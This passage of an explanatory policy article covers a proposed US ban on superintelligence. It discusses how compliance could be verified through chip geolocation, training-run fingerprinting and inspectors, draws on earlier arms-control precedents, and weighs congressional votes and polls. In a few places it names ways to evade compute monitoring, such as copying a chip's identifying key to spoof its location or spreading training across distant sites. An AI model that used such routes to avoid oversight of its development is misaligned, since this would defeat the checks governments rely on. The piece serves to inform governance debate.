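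The treaty and the deterrence strategy overlap more than their authors' reputations suggest. Both require governments to know where the chips are. MIRI's draft would also let members take protective action against a country that went ahead anyway, and Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by air strike. Unlike the deterrence strategy, a treaty would let a country show inspectors that it was complying before anyone used force.

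### Finding the chips

Any check on compliance begins with hardware. Software can estimate where a chip is by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 600 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. A chip smuggled to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 17 milliseconds to reply. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built such software, which customers could choose to install.

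The method works today if the chip's owner cooperates. But a slow reply proves nothing, because the network may just be busy, and a chip disconnected from the internet does not reply at all. A smuggler could also try to copy the secret key that identifies a chip and use a machine in Singapore to answer in its place. Preventing this requires hardware that destroys its key when opened, and engineers have not yet shown that such hardware can withstand an intelligence agency with a well-equipped laboratory.

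Experience with export controls gives some idea of how many chips go missing. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated, for the Center for a New American Security, that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The table shows why smuggling on this scale matters under MIRI's limits. It assumes that each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and that an average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts.

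| Hidden H100 chips | Power | Homes using the same power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 19 | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1,200 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 12,000 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 120,000 | 7 hours |

Satellites and electricity records can expose the largest sites. Epoch AI already tracks big data centers using satellite images and building permits, and a site that uses as much power as a city needs substations and rows of cooling equipment. But a cluster of 1,000 chips could be hidden in a factory with a plausible reason to use the 1.4 megawatts it needs. Intelligence agencies might still find the cluster through purchases or informers, but probably not through satellite images.

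Governments could therefore require owners to declare their chips and then compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they check that the uranium entering a plant matches what leaves it. Companies could start immediately, because manufacturers know whom they sold to and each chip has a serial number. The count would have to be very accurate. If a country had 2 million H100s, an error of 1 percent would hide 20,000 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in a day and a half. Older chips are harder to count, because owners have resold or scrapped them without telling anyone.

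### Checking a training run

Once inspectors have found a data center, they need to know what its chips are doing, because the same chips that answer customers' questions can also train a forbidden model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. The developer would later hand over a full account of the training, including the data and the code. Inspectors would then rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and compare the results with the fingerprints.

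Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the computation. If a company divided its run into 10,000 stretches and lied about 5 percent of them, inspectors who repeated 100 at random would have about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of missing every lie. The check would take 1 percent of the original computation.

Fingerprinting is routine, but repeating the computation is harder because chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different rounding errors, which grow during training. Inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept, and a cheater might hide something within that margin. They would also need to run the company's code without stealing it. One option is a small data center that both countries had inspected and neither controlled, with equipment that reported only whether the results matched. Nobody has built one for two governments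 that distrust each other.

A cruder check is to monitor the data passing between chips. Chips that train a large model together constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' queries need to exchange much less. Inspectors could limit the connections between chips or attach devices that measure the traffic. The difference is less clear with reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of its training time writing answers, as it would for customers.

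Training across distant sites weakens the method further. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on up to 14 machines spread over three continents. Each machine had eight H100s, half the number MIRI's draft would let people own without registering. By the 6ND rule, the run took about 6 × 10²² operations, above the draft's threshold for monitoring. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, so the run would have needed approval, but an inspector who visited any single machine would have found nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research that makes such training more efficient.

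Future chips could enforce some of the rules themselves. James Petrie and colleagues described in 2025 how a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case could block any job that broke an agreed limit. This might eventually be the best solution, but it would not cover the millions of chips already in use, and China would have to trust that an American chip contained no hidden off-switch. For the next few years, inspectors would mostly have to rely on devices they attach to existing machines.

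### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments could eventually combine six largely independent methods to check compliance. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people. Combining them matters more than any single method because a cheater would have to defeat all six. They considered projects that use thousands of advanced chips, so their conclusion does not extend to someone with a few dozen.

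Human inspectors can already count chips, check seals, read electricity meters and arrive without notice. They can also interview engineers, which might reveal a forbidden research program that counting chips would miss. The obstacle is mostly political. American labs guard their methods from one another and would hate to let in Chinese officials. The Chinese government would see American inspectors as spies, and both sides' suspicions would sometimes be justified.

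Whistleblowers are cheaper and see more. A secret project to build superintelligence would need skilled engineers, many of whom would know what they were building. California already protects employees of large AI companies who report catastrophic risks, but that is little use to an engineer in Beijing, who could face prison for telling a foreigner about a state project. A treaty could offer asylum and money to people who came forward with good evidence, but China would be unlikely to accept such a clause, and American intelligence agencies might not like it either. Research cannot overcome these objections, although it might fix chip security.

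### Lessons from earlier prohibitions

Casar compares his plan with the Cold War's limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. In an interview clip transcribed in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, he said, "We should work together with countries" to achieve "nonproliferation of artificial superintelligence". Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. John F. Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb within about a decade, and today nine do. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five of them keep their weapons and calls on all other countries to forgo them, while a superintelligence ban would have to stop the countries leading in AI, which have the most to lose from it.

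Before 1991, nuclear inspectors regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared and found little wrong, while Iraq ran a secret weapons program elsewhere, some of it close to the buildings they were visiting. Governments later gave inspectors broader rights to look for undeclared work. An AI agreement that let inspectors into only registered data centers would repeat the mistake of checking only declared sites.

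Superintelligence resembles nuclear weapons most closely in its supply chain. Few companies can make advanced chips, just as few countries can enrich uranium, and large projects of either kind need big buildings that use a lot of electricity. The similarity fades with time because the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. The uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way, and international inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one. Unlike a bomb, a finished model could also be stolen by copying it onto a hard drive.

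The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, shows what can happen without inspections. Its members promised not to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but they created no body to check. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the extent of this only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss cheaters and expose companies' secrets. AI companies would make the same two complaints. These would be easier to answer than they were in biology, since a large training run uses much more specialized equipment than a germ laboratory, which can look exactly like a vaccine plant.

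Human cloning looks like the most hopeful precedent. Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person, even though no international inspectors enforce the many national bans and the United States has no federal ban. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted only a nonbinding declaration, because countries disagreed over whether to allow the cloning of embryos for medical research. The prohibition has held anyway, probably because cloning a baby is dangerous, widely repugnant and of little use. A norm of this kind can work if few people want what it forbids, but investors have already put hundreds of billions of dollars into more capable AI.

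A gene-editing scandal shows the limits of relying on disapproval alone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. This may well have deterred other researchers, but He had already done the experiment. Governments could respond afterward because the two children were no danger to anyone else. With a superintelligence that people cannot control, inspectors would have to step in before anyone built it.

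## Getting a ban through Congress

The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, unless members set another date, and every bill that the old one has not passed then lapses. The Sanders–Casar bill will almost certainly be among them. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), it had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January, when it will get a new number and its cosponsors will have to sign up again. He and Casar can also rewrite it before reintroducing it, which would be a good time to clarify what ends the pause.

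### What "day 1" could mean

On the first day of a new Congress, the House adopts rules, which can list bills that it will vote on without waiting for committees. Republicans listed a dozen in January 2025, and one of them, the Laken Riley Act on detaining immigrants accused of theft, became law 26 days after that Congress began. But that bill had three advantages that the ban lacks: the House had passed a version of it the year before, a dozen Democratic senators supported it, and the president wanted it.

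A bill ordinarily starts in committee. The speaker can send it to every House committee with jurisdiction over part of its subject, and this bill would create a department, new crimes and export controls. It would probably go to the Oversight Committee, among others, because that committee handles reorganizations of the executive branch. Ansari sits on it now, so she might get an early vote on the bill.

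In the Senate, the bill would presumably return to the Commerce Committee, whose chair would decide whether it came to a vote. Sanders expects to chair a different committee, on health, education, labor and pensions, where he could hold hearings on AI and jobs. The bill could wait a long time in Commerce. Hawley's much milder testing bill has not advanced since the Senate sent it to the same committee in September 2025. Only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it.

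A majority can investigate much faster than it can legislate. Once the committees are organized, their Democratic chairs can summon AI executives and demand company records without the president's approval. These investigations are the most Ansari's colleagues can count on in the first weeks.

### The votes

Democrats won their 258th House seat on 22 November, a gain of 44, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* (2026). Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) put them at 53 Senate seats on the morning after the election, including two independents. Some races were still open then, and each further seat Democrats won would reduce the number of Republican senators they need by one. The table assumes that every seat is filled, every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

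| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 258 | None, with 40 votes to spare |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 53 | 7 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 53 | None, with 2 votes to spare |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 258 | 32 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 53 | 14 |

Senators can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster, and they no longer have to stand and talk to do it. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with 51 votes of their own. (Fifty would not be enough, because the vice president, who breaks ties, is a Republican.)

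That would do little to help pass a ban while Donald Trump opposes one. His term runs until 20 January 2029, 17 days after the new Congress ends, so every bill it passes will go to him. If he vetoes the ban, supporters will need two thirds of those voting in each house to override him. A coalition of 67 senators could overcome a filibuster anyway. Supporters therefore have to persuade Trump, win over dozens of Republicans or wait for another president.

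### Democrats

The bill could fail in the House despite the Democratic majority, because 41 Democratic defections would defeat it if no Republican voted for it. Democrats gained 44 seats, many of them presumably in competitive districts. If the members from those seats all voted no, the bill would get 214 votes, four short of a majority.

The bill's main support comes from the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which Casar leads and which had nearly 100 members before the election. Wu reported in September that progressives called the bill a top priority for Congress and for the party's 2028 presidential candidates. Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York is pushing it along with the sponsors, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. It is unclear how many others have signed, and Wilkins thought it remained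 to be seen whether moderates would support it. Some moderates may object that the bill would give the new AI secretary complete access to the labs' data centers and the power to redefine "advanced" AI as the technology changes.

No Democratic leader appears to have answered Ansari's post directly. The closest to a reply came from Ted Lieu, a member of the House Democratic leadership, who criticized Republicans after the election for letting the "AI industry run wild". But Lieu's bill would require off-switches rather than a ban, and he sits on the panel that House Democrats set up to choose their AI policies. Within days of the election, incoming Democrats were already preparing a batch of bills, as Wilkins reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* (2026). Those bills concern data centers' electricity use and companies' liability for harmful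 AI products.

Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a former CIA analyst who won her Senate seat in 2024 while Trump carried the state, may be the most significant convert so far. On 7 December she called for an immediate pause on developing advanced AI models and building data centers (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). She is not on the party's left, so her position suggests that a pause can attract Democrats outside that wing. In the published reports, however, she did not call for a ban on superintelligence.

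A ban would also need a president willing to sign it, and some likely candidates are more cautious than Sanders. In September, Gov. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Gov. Gavin Newsom of California ordered his state to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies, Cappelletti reported. Neither measure is a ban.

### Republicans and the White House

A few Republicans want limits on AI. The House's AI Safety and Innovation Caucus started on 19 November with 26 members, seven of them Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Even if all seven returned in January and voted to override a veto, supporters would still be 25 votes short in the House.

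The caucus is not campaigning for a ban. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that George Whitesides, a California Democrat and one of its three chairs, rejects what he calls a "false choice" between doing nothing and banning AI altogether. The Sanders–Casar bill would not ban AI altogether, but Whitesides wants "targeted" measures. Another chair, Don Beyer, signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, so signing it evidently does not stop a member from pursuing a more modest agenda in Congress.

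Other bipartisan efforts have also stopped well short of a ban. In September, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), led by one member from each party, sent Trump a letter asking for the US and China to coordinate on testing and incident reporting, and for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Republicans have been willing to defy the industry on some questions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from Trump's tax and spending bill that would have discouraged states from regulating AI. But many senators were defending their states' right to make laws, so the result is a poor guide to how they would vote on a federal ban.

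Trump has given supporters of a ban little encouragement. Sanders called AI a "national emergency" on the Senate floor in early December, but the speech had no legal effect because only a president can formally declare one. A few weeks earlier, outages had disrupted banks, air travel and a communications system at the National Security Agency. Trump said he wasn't worried, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026), and his administration denied that the outages were major coordinated cyberattacks.

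A worse incident might change the count quickly. Congress passed the Patriot Act, a long and controversial surveillance law, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Frightened legislators tend to use whatever text is ready, which is a good reason to introduce a ban that cannot pass yet. It is also a good reason to fix the definitions now, since legislators would have little time to do so after an incident.

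### Companies and advocacy groups

None of the main AI companies has endorsed the bill, although some of their employees have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be open to a pause if it were verifiable, "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely. Until then, he wants strong regulation to control the pace of the leading labs in democracies, along with chip controls and better security to slow China down. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would not meet his conditions because it would start in the United States alone.

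Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, has come closer to the sponsors' argument, writing that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Sanders can quote such warnings in a hearing, but they don't commit anyone to stop lobbying. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will ever "bite the hand that feeds it", because technology companies finance campaigns and help write their own rules.

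Advocacy groups disagree about how much to ask for. Food & Water Watch is campaigning for the bill, while the Alliance for Secure AI praised its sponsors but wants something milder. Three weeks before the sponsors published the text, the Alliance's Brendan Steinhauser urged Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, Roll Call reported. Groups like the Alliance may affect the vote more than the bill's strongest supporters, because a Republican who wants to act on superintelligence needs somebody to say which measures are acceptable.

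### What the polls asked

Sanders says Congress should listen to the public, and most Americans do want more control over AI, but whether they want a ban depends heavily on the question asked. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Most of the newer figures come from the two months before the election, including those in Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC Center survey in Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported a study by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm.

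| Source and date | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 2,000 adults | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Common Dreams, 10 September 2026 | Voters | The Sanders–Casar bill | 68% in favor |
| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | The pace of AI development | Most would slow it but not stop it |
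| Quinnipiac University Poll, 30 September 2026 | Adults | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, 47% chose slowing down |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, same survey | Adults | Independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% in favor, 9% against |
| Associated Press, 8 October 2026 | Americans | The pace of AI development | 64% said too fast |
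| Mousicos, 30 October 2026 | Voters | Companies building superintelligent AI | More than half opposed |

Nearly everyone Quinnipiac polled accepted safety standards that might slow AI down, but fewer than a third of the same respondents chose to stop when slowing down was also an option. CBS found much the same preference. A yes-or-no question about a ban leaves out the middle option that many people would choose, so it probably overstates support for a ban.

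That may also explain the 68 percent for the Sanders–Casar bill. If everyone in Quinnipiac's 30 percent supported it, about four fifths of the 47 percent who wanted to slow down would also have to say yes to reach 68. That is plausible because someone who wants AI to slow down may well accept a bill that pauses it, especially if nobody offers a gentler one. The comparison is rough, since one poll covered adults and the other voters. The voters also judged only a description of the bill, because its sponsors did not publish the full text until 13 days later. Support would probably have been lower if the question had mentioned Chinese competition or 20-year prison sentences.

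The 64 percent in the Future of Life Institute's survey includes both people who would wait for proof of safety and people who would never allow superhuman AI. Only the second group clearly wants the permanent ban in the bill. The Bryson Gillette result independently supports the institute's finding to some extent, but people can oppose what a company is doing without wanting to make it a crime.

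Fear of AI also differs somewhat from fear of superintelligence. In the Quinnipiac survey, 73 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. A ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the second worry. Pollsters would learn more by asking about the ban and the pause separately, explaining whether each could be lifted, and mentioning a drawback.

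The AP-NORC survey also found that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI, so Democrats can't assume that voters who share their worries would trust them with a new department.

### Data centers on the ballot

The November elections produced one clear result about AI, and it concerned data centers. Voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data center development, Giella reported, and Sanders called this an "unmistakable message". Gallup found that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centers in their area, with nearly half strongly opposed.

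The local data center measures were about land and power in voters' own communities, so their results cannot be added to the polls on superintelligence. Someone who voted against a local project might be happy for the company to build it in another state and train whatever it liked there. A ban on superintelligence also would not lower anyone's electricity bill or make data centers quieter, because companies could still build them to run ordinary chatbots.

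The votes still help Ansari's cause indirectly. They showed politicians that a campaign against something the AI industry wants can win almost everywhere, which may make voting for a pause look less dangerous. Slotkin combined data centers and advanced models in one demand. Legislators who do this will gain allies but may lose some of them once the local projects stop.

### What could pass separately

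Chip controls have some of the best prospects, because a Republican can support them as a measure against China without accepting any claim about extinction. Slotkin wants to stop chip sales to China, and Amodei also wants tighter controls. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek that she expected restraints to come through export controls and product liability, and that she doubted the law offered a way to impose an industry-wide pause. Congress could create such a way by statute, but she seems right about which restraints to expect.

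Mandatory testing and incident reporting could also win support from both parties, and the public already supports independent standards by a wide margin. Trump could veto these measures as well, and Congress overrode only one of his ten first-term vetoes, on a defense bill. Supporters would do better to attach the measures to a bill he needs, such as the annual defense bill.

Some steps do not need the president's signature. Slotkin has proposed a joint committee on AI safety, modeled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee atomic energy. The two houses can set up a joint committee by a resolution that does not go to the president, although senators could filibuster it. The House could create its own committee with 218 votes. Neither committee could ban anything, but one with expert staff could spend two years working out definitions and triggers for a later Congress to use.

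Congress could also bar federal spending on developing superintelligence. Since 1996, it has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos by attaching the Dickey–Wicker amendment to annual spending bills. A similar rule for superintelligence would cover the Pentagon, which the Sanders–Casar ban might not. But it would expire each year unless Congress renewed it, and it wouldn't stop privately funded labs.

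The ban on superintelligence is easier to vote for without the pause, since no company would have to stop selling anything on the day it passed. Some Republicans might accept the ban alone, although it would leave companies free to develop AI that comes close to superintelligence. The pause would do more in the short run but is much harder to pass, because it would affect the leading labs immediately. Even if Congress somehow enacted the pause over a veto, Trump would still choose the secretary whose rules would end it.
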